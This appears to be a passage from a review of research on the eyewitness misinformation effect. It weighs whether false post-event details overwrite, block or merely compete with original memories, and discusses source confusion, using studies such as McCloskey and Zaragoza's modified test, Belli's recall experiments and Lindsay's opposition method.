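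The results for the new brand provide a better reply. A student who rejects the Coke because the can was a 7-Up has the same reason to reject the Sunkist, so misled students should have rejected new brands more often than controls did. Controls wrongly accepted new brands 24% of the time, which left misled students able to show a lower rate, but the two groups' rates were the same. The assumption of a single can therefore probably doesn't explain the whole 22-point drop for the original. Deference might still explain some of it, because a student who remembers the Coke but trusts the narrative would reject the Coke without treating the Sunkist any differently.

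Some students evidently remembered both brands. In the misled condition, 19% said they had seen both the original brand and the false one. Only about 10% of controls accepted both the original and a brand that nobody had shown or mentioned to them. Some of the 19% must therefore have been students who tend to say yes, but the excess over controls is good evidence that both memories survived in a minority. For these students, the false brand had neither erased the memory of the original nor blocked access to it.

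The students also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When they had received no false information, they were more confident in their correct answers than in their mistakes, as people usually are. When they had received false information, this pattern reversed for the misleading item. Those who wrongly accepted it gave an average rating of 3.6, and those who correctly rejected it gave 3.0. Like the fast, confident answers in the reaction-time study, these ratings are evidence that the students were not guessing, but they do not show whether the students ever formed a memory of the Coke.

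Tversky and Tuchin thought their results suggested that original memories had become less accessible. They did not claim to have shown that these memories were replaced, and they accepted that some students had learned only one brand or none.

### Accepting a false detail without losing a true one

The psychologist Robert Belli reported a similar experiment in *Influences of Misleading Postevent Information* (1989). He also used yes-or-no questions, but asked each participant only one about each critical detail. Misled participants again recognised the original less often than controls. Tversky and Tuchin thought that Belli's procedure avoided the objection about a single can, because nobody had to compare several brands. But participants asked only about the hammer could still remember the screwdriver from the narrative and reject the hammer for that reason. Belli's misled participants were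 also better than controls at rejecting the new item, a sign of such reasoning that was missing at Stanford.

Belli distinguished *misinformation interference*, in which the false detail makes the original harder to remember, from *misinformation acceptance*, in which people adopt the false detail without any such loss. He did not attribute the whole effect to interference. In his second experiment, he estimated the share of correct answers that came from a real memory of the original at 32.6% for control details and 26% for misled ones. This 6.6-point difference means that about a fifth of the memories that would otherwise have supported a correct answer no longer did so. Participants saw each slide for five seconds, received the false information five minutes after the slides, and took the test ten minutes after that.

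Loftus and Hoffman thought Belli had been too timid in claiming impairment, but they also conceded much of McCloskey and Zaragoza's argument. They imagined a man named Mike who sees a robber take a hammer from a hardware store. Before the police arrive, a customer named Maria tells him it was a screwdriver, and Mike later tells the police it was a screwdriver. Her remark may have damaged his memory of the hammer. He may also remember the hammer but trust her memory more than his own, or he may have no memory of the tool and either repeat what she said or guess.

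How often each of these happens depends on timing. If Maria speaks to Mike minutes after the robbery and the police question him months later, he may have forgotten both tools and guess. If she speaks to him months after the robbery and the police question him soon afterwards, he has probably forgotten the hammer but remembers her remark, so he accepts the screwdriver as part of his own memory. If he had already forgotten the hammer when she spoke to him, her remark cannot have damaged his memory of it.

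Loftus and Hoffman considered acceptance of misinformation important in its own right, but it does not answer McCloskey and Zaragoza's question of whether the original memory is impaired, because a person can form a new memory without changing the old one.

### What the combined experiments found

By the early 1990s, researchers had run enough experiments with the modified test to pool them. Payne and colleagues found 48 comparisons between misled and control items in 13 articles and book chapters. They dropped four in which nearly everyone answered correctly, because those could not have shown an effect. Only 14 of the remaining 44 had produced a significant deficit on their own, so a simple count would support McCloskey and Zaragoza.

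Across all 44 comparisons, however, accuracy averaged 71.7% for misled items and 75.8% for control items. Misled participants did worse in 30 of the 40 comparisons that were not tied, and a gap this consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance. Loftus and colleagues had warned that a two-choice test would miss a gap of about this size. If every answer came from a different person, an experiment would need roughly 1,800 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of four points. Tversky and Tuchin had 72 in each. Finding no significant result in 30 comparisons is therefore poor evidence that the misinformation had no effect.

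Control participants scored higher in the comparisons with a significant deficit, averaging 81.1% against 73.6% in the others. This pattern is expected because lost memories lower the score only slightly when few people remember the detail to begin with. A control score of 60% means that only about 20 people in 100 remember it, and if the false information makes one in six of them lose the memory, the score falls by less than two points. At a control score of 85%, about 70 people remember it, and the same rate of loss lowers the score by nearly six points. Near 100%, the deficit should disappear, because people with excellent memories notice the false detail and reject it.

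Across all 44 comparisons, the control score and the deficit correlated at 0.54. Part of this correlation may be an artefact, because the deficit is the control score minus the misled score, so a control group that does well by luck will also seem to show a large deficit. Payne and colleagues answered that luck should have produced equally large gaps in the opposite direction, and there were hardly any. That shows the average deficit is real, but a constant deficit of four points plus some luck would produce the same lopsided results and still give a correlation.

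The deficit was also larger when at least a day passed between the event and the test. People forget over a day, so they should have had less memory to lose, but control participants scored higher in the experiments with long delays, probably because researchers who planned a long delay made the details easier to learn. In one set of experiments, published in 1992, Belli and three colleagues showed each slide for five seconds if the test came after a long delay, and for 0.3 seconds if it came soon. In such a comparison, the effect of the delay can't be separated from the effect of better learning.

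The individual results that Payne and colleagues list make it doubtful that a long delay is the deciding factor. Seven of the 14 significant deficits came from the psychologist Carla Chandler, who followed McCloskey and Zaragoza's procedure with quite different materials. All seven were found in tests given in the same session as the event. In her 1991 experiments, five comparisons within a single session showed deficits of five to 11 points, while four comparisons after at least a day showed almost none, although the control scores were only slightly lower.

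Five more of the significant deficits came from two studies of children's memory, with gaps of 12 to 18 points. In one, false information impaired the performance of four-year-olds but not eight-year-olds. Youth alone can't explain the deficits, though, because Zaragoza's experiments with preschool children found no significant deficit. The remaining two significant deficits came from Belli and colleagues' experiments with long delays, in which the critical objects were at the centre of the slides. Researchers had generally found no significant deficit when they used background objects like McCloskey and Zaragoza's and tested memory within an hour.

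The pooled scores allow a rough estimate of the damage. If people who do not remember a detail guess, a control score of 75.8% means that about 52 in 100 remember it, and a misled score of 71.7% means that about 43 do. So about one in six of the people who would have remembered the detail could not use that memory after receiving the false information, which is close to Belli's estimate of one in five. The claim that memory is not impaired at all is therefore probably wrong. But even if all of the eight or so people affected in every 100 chose the misleading item on a standard test, they would account for only about a quarter of the 35-point gap that McCloskey and Zaragoza found there. The rest could be people who filled a gap in their memory with the false information or deferred to it.

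The modified test cannot show whether the people affected had lost their memory of the hammer or just could not recall it, because either way they would have to guess between the hammer and the wrench.

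## The case for competition at retrieval

Decades before the first misinformation experiments, memory researchers were asking whether forgotten memories are lost or just hard to recall. Their best-known answer was interference theory, which holds that people forget things largely because of other things they have learned.

In the classic experiment, people learn a list of word pairs, known as A-B, such as "table" and "river". They then learn a second list, A-C, which gives the same first words new partners, so "table" now goes with "candle". When later asked for the original partner of "table", they do worse than a control group that learned only the first list. Tversky and Tuchin noted that a misinformation experiment has the same structure. The drink on the office desk is A, the Coke in the slides is B and the 7-Up in the narrative is C.

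Interference theorists also disagreed about what happens to B. John McGeoch argued in 1932 and 1942 that "river" and "candle" both stay attached to "table" and compete as answers. Melton and Irwin objected in 1940 that most people who got the answer wrong gave no answer at all, rather than saying "candle". They concluded that competition explained only some of the forgetting, and that learning the second list also made people unlearn the first.

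In 1959, Barnes and Underwood let people give both words they had learned for the same cue, say "river" first and "candle" later. Some gave both, so learning "candle" had not erased "river" for them. Others could give only one word or neither, although they had all shown earlier that they knew both. Competition over which word to say can't explain why someone gives only "candle" when they are free to add "river". Either they have unlearned "river", or "candle" is keeping it from coming to mind.

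### Winning a contest and blocking access

The retrieval competition account has two versions. In the simpler one, a person can still retrieve both memories but reports the false item because it is stronger, perhaps from being more recent. This can happen only if the false item is one of the possible answers. In the other version, the false item *blocks* the original, making it harder to retrieve even on a test that leaves the false item out.

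The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that every item has a strength in memory, and that people choose between two items in proportion to their strengths:

- chance of choosing the original = strength of the original ÷ (strength of the original + strength of the other item)

Suppose the hammer from the slides has a strength of 3 and a tool that was never shown or mentioned has a strength of 1. The screwdriver has a strength of 5 for people who have read about it. Controls then choose the hammer 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time on either test. Misled people choose it 3/(3 + 5) = 37.5% of the time on the standard test, and 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time on the modified test, where the screwdriver is not an option.

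These figures are close to the scores McCloskey and Zaragoza reported in 1985, although the memory of the hammer keeps its strength of 3 throughout. Many choices of strengths could fit the first two scores, so only the third is a real prediction, and the no-harm view makes the same one. Equal scores on the modified test therefore count against replacement and strong blocking, but they don't show whether the people who chose the screwdriver on the standard test had no memory of the hammer or had one that was weaker than their memory of the screwdriver.

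Blocking would lower the strength that the hammer has at the time of the test:

| Effect of the screwdriver on the hammer | Hammer's strength | Misled, standard test | Misled, modified test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 3 | 37.5% | 75% |
| Slight blocking | 2.4 | 32% | 71% |
| Strong blocking | 1.5 | 23% | 60% |
| Complete blocking | 1 | 17% | 50% |

The combined experiments with the modified test showed a deficit of about four points, which matches the row for slight blocking. On these numbers, a false detail weakens the original memory by about a fifth, and most of the effect on the standard test comes from competition between the two memories. The same deficit could also occur if a few people had lost the original memory completely.

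### Looking for blocking

In 1987, Zaragoza, McCloskey and Jamis used a recall test to look for blocking. Some people saw a soft-drink can in the slides and then read that it was a can of Planters peanuts. The test asked for the brand of the soft drink, so "Planters" could not be the answer. Ayers and Reder report that misled people recalled the right brand as often as controls, whether recall was around 30% or 60%. This is evidence against blocking, though not against every form of it, because asking about a soft drink steers people away from peanuts. A false brand of soft drink might have impaired recall more.

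In 1988, Schooler, Foster and Loftus found that people did worse on a later memory test after being forced to choose a false answer. Their participants saw Ivory soap in slides of a burglary and then took a test that offered only Dawn and Palmolive. When a later test paired Ivory with another new brand, they did worse than on details that the earlier test had skipped. Neither Dawn nor Palmolive was an option on the later test, so simple competition between the available answers can't explain the result.

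Belli concluded from an experiment reported in 1993 that accepting a false detail had not blocked memory of the true one. His participants saw slides that included a can of Folgers coffee, and some then read that it was Maxwell House. All were then asked whether they had seen Maxwell House in the slides, and 62.5% of misled participants said yes, compared with 32.5% of controls. In a final choice between Folgers and Nescafé, misled participants who had said yes picked Folgers about as often as controls who had said yes (60% and 61.5% of the time).

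But a control participant who says yes to Maxwell House has also accepted a false brand. Ayers and Reder argued that the fair comparison would have been with people who took no intermediate test. People who accept a brand that nobody has mentioned probably also had a poor memory of the can already. Belli's result is therefore weak evidence against blocking.

### Restoring the order of events

If the original memory is only hard to reach, a better cue should bring it back. In 1983, Bekerian and Bowers reported that the order of the test questions could be such a cue. They found a misinformation effect when the questions came in random order, but not when they followed the order of the slides. Reordering the questions could not restore a memory that the false detail had overwritten.

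Bekerian and two colleagues explained the result in 1985 with the *headed records* model, in which memory stores each experience as a separate record under a short heading. A question prompts a description of what to look for, and a person retrieves the record whose heading fits that description. If several headings fit, the person retrieves the most recent record. A question about the sign, asked out of sequence, fits both the slides and the later questionnaire, so the person retrieves the questionnaire's record. When the questions follow the order of the slides, that order becomes part of the description, and the person retrieves the older record.

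The explanation is elegant, but Bekerian and Bowers's finding that chronological order removed the misinformation effect may not be real. McCloskey and Zaragoza tried to replicate the finding and could not. Ayers and Reder knew of no other experiment that had produced it, and suspected that Bekerian and Bowers had tested too few people to detect the misinformation effect.

### Slower answers

Competition between memories could also show up as slower answers. Loftus, Donders and colleagues (1989), in *Creating new memories that are quickly accessed and confidently held*, timed people on both tests, using McCloskey and Zaragoza's office theft. In the first experiment, 153 students took the modified test and got 68% right on misled details and 64% on control details. In the second, 176 students read three narratives instead of one, and scored 64% and 63%. The false details did not lower accuracy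 in either experiment, but students answered more slowly when they had read one, whether they chose the right item or the wrong one.

The delay has two obvious explanations. A student who remembers only the screwdriver is briefly puzzled not to find it on the screen, then guesses. A student who remembers both tools may take longer to retrieve the hammer because the screwdriver interferes. Lewis and Anderson had found this kind of delay in 1976, after teaching people invented facts about public figures, such as that Napoleon came from India. The more invented facts people learned, the longer they took to recognise a true one, such as that Napoleon was an emperor. Psychologists call this the *fan effect*, after the fan of links that spread out from a single idea. It slows access to an old fact without necessarily changing the memory of it.

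Loftus and colleagues thought both explanations were right. About 35% of answers on the modified test were wrong, and if these were guesses, about as many guesses should have been right. So of the 65% of answers that were correct, about 35 points were lucky guesses and 30 came from real memories. If the false details had slowed only the guesses, correct answers should on average have slowed about half as much as wrong ones. Correct answers slowed just as much, so retrieval of real memories had apparently slowed too.

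This evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. Each student answered only four critical questions, two of them about misled details, and response times vary widely, so the experiments could easily have missed a difference between the two delays. A student may also remember the hammer well but hesitate because they expected the answer to be the screwdriver.

On the standard test, by contrast, misled students were no slower overall than controls in the first experiment and were faster in the second. This suggests that few students were weighing two memories against each other, though Loftus and colleagues could not rule out a mixture of slow students who did and fast students who remembered only the false detail. But memories could compete without conscious weighing, and a much stronger one could win at once. The fast answers are compatible with a surviving memory of the hammer but aren't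 evidence for it.

### Interference that wears off

Recovery over time would be better evidence, because a person cannot recover a memory that no longer exists. Carla Chandler's experiments provided some evidence of this kind. In 1989 she showed people slides of natural scenes, such as lilies floating in a pond, and followed some of them with a similar scene. People then chose between the original scene and a third one that resembled both. Those who had seen the second scene did worse in the two experiments where people remembered the scenes fairly well, but no worse in the two where scores were near chance.

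Windschitl (1996) notes that the memory deficit in Chandler's experiments had disappeared 48 hours later, and repeats Chandler's argument that an altered or erased memory can't recover.

Windschitl had worked with Belli on the 1992 experiments, in which longer delays went with longer exposures. Windschitl's own experiments removed this flaw. People saw a series of faces with labels such as "bride", then a second, similar face for some of the labels. On the test, they chose between the original bride and a new one. People did worse on the labels with a second face than on the others after 10 and 45 minutes, but not after 48 hours or a week.

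In one of these experiments, control scores fell from 74.8% after 45 minutes to 69.1% after 48 hours, as expected from ordinary forgetting. Scores for faces that had been followed by a similar one rose from 63.2% to 68.6%. If people who did not remember a face were guessing, about 26 in 100 could use their memory of the original after 45 minutes, and about 37 in 100 could after 48 hours. Scores were lower still after a week, so the deficit relative to control scores had disappeared by 48 hours while people still remembered some of the faces.

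This is the best evidence in this line of work that interference can make a memory temporarily inaccessible. But the second bride was not misinformation, because nobody told the participants that she was the woman they had seen before. They had no reason to correct their memory of the first. A supporter of replacement could accept that memories of faces and ponds recovered and still argue that a witness who believes a false report updates the original memory.

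### An activation model

Ayers and Reder tried to explain these findings with a general model of memory called SAC, short for "source of activation confusion". The model treats memory as a network of concepts with links between them. Each concept has a level of activation, which determines how available it is. In the traffic sign experiment, it works as follows:

1. The witness sees the stop sign. Memory links "stop sign" to the concept of the sign in that scene, and also to features of the setting, such as the slide show.
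2. The witness reads about a yield sign. Memory adds a second link from the same concept to "yield sign", along with features of the questionnaire. The first link remains.
3. Concepts and links grow stronger with use and weaken with time, quickly at first and then more slowly.
4. A question about the sign activates that concept. Activation spreads along its links in proportion to their relative strength, so the yield sign takes some of the activation that would otherwise have gone to the stop sign.
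5. The witness gives whichever answer is more active. People can tell that an idea is active but not why, so they have to infer where it came from and sometimes get this wrong.

The fourth step produces a mild form of blocking. The yield sign receives a share of the activation even when it is not among the answers, so the model predicts a small deficit on the modified test. The combined experiments show such a deficit.

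The third step is meant to explain the recovery over time. Suppose that two faces start out equally strong in memory, that people see the second 20 minutes after the first, and that each face's strength is inversely proportional to the square root of the time since it was seen. Ten minutes after the second face, the first receives 37% of the activation. Its share rises to 45% after 45 minutes and almost 50% after two days, because the 20-minute gap is then small compared with the time since either face was seen.

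The model predicts the right direction of effect, but the size is harder to explain. In the control condition, the original face receives all the activation because there is no second face. A second face should still take about half the activation even after two days, so the model should predict a smaller deficit rather than none. Windschitl found a difference of only half a point. Ayers and Reder say that the interference becomes "proportionally muted", but they never fitted the model to data from misinformation experiments, so it is hard to know how much recovery it predicts. The model also implies that misled people should generally respond more slowly, because activation is divided among more links, but on the standard test they did not. A 2026 result on recovery also counts against activation accounts.

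The activation model explains experiments that reverse the usual order better than simple blocking does. In these experiments, people read the false details before they see the slides. On a yes-or-no test they still accept false details, and the effect is nearly as large as in the usual order. If the most recent memory always blocked older ones, people should remember the slides and reject the false details. Replacement also has trouble explaining the result, because there is no memory of the slides to overwrite when people read the false details. In the activation model, the earlier false detail is still active enough for people to say yes to it. But the no-harm view can explain this too, since someone who missed the sign in the slides may fill the gap with what they read beforehand.

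Ayers and Reder knew of only one other formal model of the misinformation effect, Janet Metcalfe's CHARM (1990), which blends the false detail into the original memory. They doubted it could explain why impairment fades with time. In all six of Metcalfe's simulations of the modified test, the misled condition scored slightly higher than the control condition, though probably by chance.

### When people notice the change

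Both versions of competition predict that a false detail will either have no effect on memory for the original or make it worse. Putnam, Sungkhasettee and Roediger (2017), in *When Misinformation Improves Memory*, found that false details are sometimes associated with better memory for the original. In each of two experiments, 72 students saw six slide shows of 50 photographs and then read a description of each show. For example, a man breaking into a car found $1 bills, and the text either repeated this, mentioned only "U.S. currency" or said they were $20 bills. The test options were the original item, the misleading item and a new one.

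Half of the students had to press a key when the text contradicted the photographs. They caught 44% of the changes in the first experiment and 40% in the second. When they missed a change, they later recognised the original detail less often than they recognised details the text had left vague. When they caught a change, the misinformation effect disappeared in the first experiment and reversed in the second.

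Remembering at the test that a detail had changed mattered even more. After each answer, the students in the first experiment said where they remembered the detail from, and those in the second said whether the text had differed from the photographs. In both, students who remembered the change recognised the original more often than they recognised the vague details.

This result is hard to explain by replacement, because a student who remembers that the photographs showed $1 bills and the text said $20 has kept both versions. It is especially hard to reconcile with the reconsolidation account. To notice the contradiction, a student has to recall the photograph while reading the false version, which is when, on that account, the old memory should be open to overwriting. Yet students remembered these details well. Replacement could still occur when a student doesn't notice the change, and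 Putnam and colleagues did find the usual harm to memory in those cases.

Their explanation is that noticing a change gives people extra practice at recalling the original, and that remembering the change helps them tell the two versions apart. Chandler and two colleagues also found in 2001, using a different procedure, that later information could improve memory for the original, possibly because people silently recalled it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Detecting Misinformation Can Improve Memory Later On*, Putnam contrasts this with classic interference theory, which suggests that change is almost always bad for memory.

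The improvement may be partly an illusion. Students can notice a change only if they remember the original, so the changes they notice tend to involve details they already remember well. The vague details used for comparison include everything, remembered or not. Putnam and colleagues accounted for some details being easier to remember and some students having better memories, and found that remembering the change still predicted correct answers. But their check works with averages, so it can't adjust for a particular student having looked closely at a particular banknote.

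More memorable details were also less prone to misinformation. The more often students recognised the original detail after a vague description, the less often they chose the misleading item after a false one, with a correlation of −0.55 across the details. In the meta-analysis of fifty years of research, better control memory went with a larger misinformation effect, but that effect was measured by comparing misled scores with control scores. The correlation here concerns only how often misled students chose the false item, and they have fewer gaps to fill when the detail is memorable.

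The evidence that both versions can survive holds whether or not noticing a change really improves memory. It also shows that the relative strength of the two memories can't be all that matters. A student who remembers the $1 bills from the photographs and the $20 bills from the text can answer correctly even if the $20 bills come to mind first.

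## The case for confusion about the source

Someone who remembers both the $1 bills and the $20 bills can give the right answer only if they also remember which were in the photographs. The psychologists Marcia Johnson, Stephen Lindsay and Maria Zaragoza argue that many misled witnesses mistake the source of what they remember. In their view, memories carry no label showing where they came from, so people infer the origin of a detail when they remember it, usually without noticing. Johnson and her colleagues call this process *source monitoring*.

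People judge where a memory came from by its qualities. Memories of things seen usually have more colour, shape and spatial detail than memories of things read. These qualities are usually a good enough guide, but the two kinds of memory overlap in them. Someone who reads that the repairman hid the calculator under a screwdriver may picture the toolbox with a screwdriver in it and later mistake that image for a memory of the slide.

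People should mistake reading for seeing more often than the reverse, because they often picture what they read but rarely turn what they see into text. Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, found some evidence of this. In their largest experiment, people said they had both seen and read 14% of the false details they reported, though they had only read them. They said the same of 5% of the original details, which they had only seen.

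Source confusion also explains why the misinformation effect still occurs when people read the false details before they see the slides, since two memories can resemble each other regardless of which came first.

### Asking where a detail came from

If people are misjudging the source, the wording of the test should matter. Lindsay and Johnson examined this in 1989. People looked at a picture of an office and then read a description of it. For some of them, the description mentioned objects that were not in the picture. In the memory test, one group answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture, and another group said whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither.

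On the yes-or-no test, misled people accepted the suggested objects more often than controls did. When people were asked for the source of their memories, the difference shrank or disappeared. Lindsay and Johnson argued that a yes-or-no question lets people accept anything that seems familiar, while a question about the source makes them examine the memory more closely.

The closer look could help only if memory still held some information about where the object came from. This is hard to reconcile with the "destructive updating" that Loftus and colleagues had described. If a suggested object had become part of the stored scene, it should seem like something the person saw, however the experimenter words the question. But the suggested objects only added to the office and contradicted nothing in it, so the experiment couldn't show what happens to an original detail when a false one contradicts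 it.

Zaragoza and Koshmider, also in 1989, distinguished believing that a detail was in the slides from remembering seeing it there. They found little sign that misled people thought they remembered seeing the false details.

These two studies showed that questions about the source matter, but also that people often answer them correctly, which complicates the source confusion account. If misled witnesses can usually tell what they saw from what they read, then many of their errors on ordinary tests come from careless judgement or trust in the narrative, and confusion about the source may be rare.

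### Forbidding the false detail

In 1990 Lindsay used a method that set people's tendency to report the false detail against their knowledge of where it came from. Larry Jacoby and his colleagues had developed this *opposition* method to study how people mistake an obscure name for a famous one. Before the memory test, Lindsay told people, truthfully, that any answers to the questions in the narrative were wrong and that they must not report them.

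Someone who knows that the screwdriver came from the narrative now has good reason to leave it out, even if they had trusted the narrative. So does someone who wants to please the experimenter, since that now means not saying "screwdriver". If people still report the false details more often than controls guess them, they must have lost track of the source.

Lindsay made the source easy to remember for some people and hard for others. In the easy condition, people received the narrative two days after the slides, in different circumstances, and took the test shortly afterwards. In the hard condition, they received it minutes after the slides, in similar circumstances, and took the test two days later.

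People in the easy condition reported the false details no more often than controls, so they had evidently understood the instruction and could follow it. People in the hard condition received the same instruction but reported the false details more often than controls. Trust and compliance can't explain this difference, which makes it the strongest evidence that some misled people sincerely mistake the source.

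The result is also a problem for the simplest version of retrieval competition, in which the stronger memory wins. The narrative was more recent in the easy condition, so memory for its false details should have been stronger there. Yet people reported those details less often, because they could more easily tell where they came from.

### Claims to have seen the false detail

The opposition method reveals source confusion indirectly, through answers that people should have withheld. In 1994, Zaragoza and Lane asked people directly in five experiments and found that misled people sometimes say they remember seeing things that were only suggested to them. They said so more often when the suggestions came in questions about the event than in a narrative. This fits the theory, because a person has to recall the scene to answer a question about it, and is then likely to picture the suggested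 object there.

These findings are compatible with the no-harm view that Zaragoza defended in 1985, because a person can falsely remember seeing a screwdriver and still have an intact memory of the hammer.

The second experiment by Belli and colleagues measured how common such claims were among 77 high school students. The students saw the slides of the office theft, each read a narrative with two false details, and about ten minutes later answered two questions about each object. One asked what the slides had shown and the other what the narrative had mentioned. The instructions made it very clear that the narrative contained false suggestions, and told students to leave an answer blank if they did not remember it.

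There were 154 pairs of questions about objects the story had described falsely. Students gave the false detail 103 times, and 33 of those times (32%) they said it had been in the slides. In 28 of the 33, they said it had been in both the slides and the story. Guessing explains only a few of the 33, because students said they had seen the equivalent detail about 6% of the time when the story had not mentioned it, compared with 21% when it had.

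Compliance is also an unlikely explanation. The students knew the story was unreliable, and they could show they had read it carefully without claiming to have seen anything.

But in another 62 cases, the students correctly attributed the false detail to the story and left the question about the slides blank because they knew they did not remember what they had seen. On a standard test, many of them would probably have picked the false detail anyway. Some students in this experiment did sincerely confuse the source, but it was more common for them to have a gap in memory that a forced choice would have led them to fill.

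### Three states behind the same answer

A witness who says there was a screwdriver in the toolbox may be in one of three states of mind. In *sincere misattribution*, the witness seems to remember seeing the screwdriver in the scene. In *belief without a sense of having seen it*, the witness is convinced that the screwdriver was there but doesn't remember seeing it, just as someone can be sure that a friend's kitchen has a sink without remembering the sink. In *deference*, the witness knows that the screwdriver came from the narrative but reports it anyway, either because they trust the narrative or to please the experimenter.

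Only sincere misattribution is source confusion in the full sense. Belief can involve it, if the witness has forgotten reading about the screwdriver, but a person may also remember reading about it and simply accept it as true. The three states should respond differently to the tests described above:

| State | Asked whether the screwdriver was in the slides | Asked where they remember it from | Told that the narrative is wrong |
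|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere misattribution | Says yes | Says they saw it | Still reports it |
| Belief without a sense of having seen it | Says yes | Says they read it, or that they only believe it was there | Drops it if they remember reading it |
| Deference | Says yes | Says they read it, if they feel free to | Drops it |

The yes-or-no question cannot distinguish between deference, belief and misattribution. The opposition method removes deference, but people may still report some false details because they believe them and have forgotten where they learned them. A question about the source can separate belief from misattribution only if it offers a different answer for each.

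Researchers now often add a source question to a standard misinformation experiment, but the answer options are a weak point. Martínez, Barberia and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2024), in *Proneness to false memory generation predicts pseudoscientific belief endorsement*, showed 170 people two stories in pictures and, a day later, gave them sentences with false details. After a multiple-choice test on the pictures, participants said whether each answer was based on the pictures, the sentences, both, or a guess. The researchers counted a false memory as "robust" only if the person attributed the false detail to the pictures or to both.

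This measure is stricter than counting every wrong answer, and it should exclude people who openly deferred to the sentences. But the source question offers no option for someone who believes a detail was in the pictures without remembering seeing it, and such a person may well choose "pictures". Participants also get the source question after they have answered a question about the pictures, so some may claim to have seen the detail to stay consistent.

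Martínez and colleagues also dropped an answer option that earlier researchers had offered to people who remembered that the pictures and the sentences had conflicted. They considered it ambiguous, but it was the option most likely to identify people who still remembered both versions.

### Is the original still there?

Source confusion is a mistake about where the false detail came from, so it doesn't show whether the original memory survives. A witness who sincerely remembers seeing a screwdriver may still have a memory of the hammer, may have had that memory overwritten, or may never have noticed the hammer. Lindsay and Johnson's office experiment shows that source confusion can occur without an original detail, because people accepted objects that had no counterpart in the picture.

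Lindsay's 1990 experiment provides evidence that the two problems can occur separately. In both the hard and easy conditions, people recalled fewer of the original details when the narrative had contradicted them. People in the easy condition successfully kept the screwdriver out of their answers but still had more trouble recalling the hammer, so confusion about where the screwdriver came from can't be the reason. Some people may have remembered the hammer but withheld it, fearing that it was the forbidden answer. That seems more likely in the hard condition, where they had trouble telling the sources apart.

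In three of their experiments, Belli and colleagues avoided this problem by letting participants report both the hammer and the screwdriver. They warned participants that the narrative had been wrong about some objects, then asked them to write down every answer they remembered from either source.

In the first experiment, 72 students recalled 37% of the original details that the narrative had contradicted and 47% of the control details. But the instructions encouraged guessing, and a control participant who has no answer is more likely to guess than a misled one who can write "screwdriver". To measure the effect of guessing, the researchers tested 36 more students on slides with the critical objects removed. Their guesses would have been correct 7.8% of the time in the control condition and 2.8% in the misled condition, so lucky guesses could explain about half of the ten-point gap.

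The third experiment controlled better for guessing. Each of 288 students saw only three of the six critical objects, so their answers about the other three measured guessing. The guessing rate was about 7% whatever the narrative contained. Students recalled 36% of the original details in the control conditions and 26% in the misled condition. Recall did not differ significantly between control narratives that used a neutral word such as "tool" and those that left the object out, so the gap was not due to neutral words reminding people of what they had seen. A fourth experiment used sets of objects that were about equally easy to remember, and the gap widened to 43% against 27%.

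These losses are larger than the modified test usually shows. In the third experiment, nearly a third of the original details that people would otherwise have recalled were missing after guesses were subtracted, compared with about one in six in the pooled results from the modified test. The comparison is rough because recall is harder than choosing between two items. The losses also don't appear in every study. When Chan and colleagues let people report both versions of the details from *24*, the Tetris players showed no significant loss.

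Many of the people who recalled the original detail had clearly kept both versions. In the third experiment, 75 students recalled the original despite being given a false detail, and 47 also wrote down the false one. In the fourth, both details appeared in 24 of 32 such cases. In these cases, the false detail can't have replaced the original memory or completely blocked access to it.

Source confusion is sometimes described as remembering both details but assigning each to the wrong source. None of the 154 pairs of answers in Belli and colleagues' second experiment fits this description. Students answered separate questions about the slides and the story, so a student who had mixed them up would have given the false detail for the slides and the original for the story. The students remembered few original details even in the control condition (16%), so there were few to mix up. Still, in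 all 33 cases where students claimed to have seen the false detail, the original was missing from their answers.

Belli and colleagues suggested that source confusion may keep the original from coming to mind. The false detail is usually easier to recall because people read it more recently and paid more attention to it. A witness who recalls it first and believes they saw it has no reason to keep searching. On the modified test, the false detail is not among the answers, so the witness searches further and may find the original. This would explain why the standard test produces a much larger effect even if the original memory survives.

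This explanation combines source confusion with retrieval competition. It fits the standard test better than it fits the researchers' own experiments, in which the instructions asked for both answers and gave people a reason to keep searching. The researchers also left open whether the false detail may degrade the stored original in some conditions, such as a long delay between the event and the test.

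## Can the original memory be recovered?

The replacement and coexistence accounts differ most on whether a later cue or warning can bring the original memory back. A successful recovery is stronger evidence than a failed one. If misled people later report the hammer they saw more often than guessing would allow, the memory must have survived in some of them. After a failure, supporters of coexistence can always say the cue was wrong, as Loftus and colleagues recognized in 1978. A failure is still some evidence against coexistence if the same method usually revives memories that people certainly have, but it is very little evidence if nobody knows whether the method works. Even if ten of 100 misled people recover the memory of the hammer, the other 90 may have lost it or never noticed the hammer.

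### Warnings after the false information

The obvious way to check whether the original memory survives is to tell people that the narrative was unreliable before testing them. The earliest such experiment that Blank and Launay knew of when they wrote *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (2014) was by Greene, Flynn and Loftus in 1982. The researchers told some participants that the police cadet who had written the narrative was inexperienced. This warning reduced the misinformation effect when it came before the narrative, but not when it came afterwards. Someone who thought misinformation replaces the original memory could have taken the failure of the later warning as a sign that the narrative had already overwritten it.

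A year later, Christiaansen and Ochalek reported the opposite in *Editing misleading information from memory*. Their participants could discard the false details and recover the original ones even when the warning came 45 minutes after the misleading text. The researchers concluded that the two memories coexist. They credited their success to a clear warning and a better test of whether people could retrieve the original. If they were right, the earlier failure was due more to the vagueness of the hint about a cadet than to lost memories.

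McCloskey and Zaragoza objected that someone warned about the misinformation can reject the false item without remembering the original. The standard test offers only the original hammer and the false screwdriver, so a person who rejects the screwdriver gets the answer right by elimination.

The earlier example of 100 people shows how badly this could mislead an experimenter. Suppose the false detail has overwritten the hammer in 15 of the 40 people who remembered it, so that 25 still remember it and 75 do not. The experimenter now warns everyone. If 15 of the 75 recall that the screwdriver came from the narrative, they choose the hammer by elimination. The remaining 60 guess, and 30 of them are right. The score is 25 + 15 + 30, or 70%, the same as for controls. The misinformation effect has disappeared even though 15 people have lost their memory of the hammer.

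Elimination helps less when there are more alternatives, and least in a recall test, where someone who rules out "screwdriver" still has to come up with "hammer". Even in a recall test, a correct answer after a warning may not mean that an inaccessible memory has been recovered. A person who remembered the hammer all along but trusted the narrative will report the hammer once they stop trusting the narrative. Their memory survived, which counts against replacement, but they could already retrieve it before the warning.

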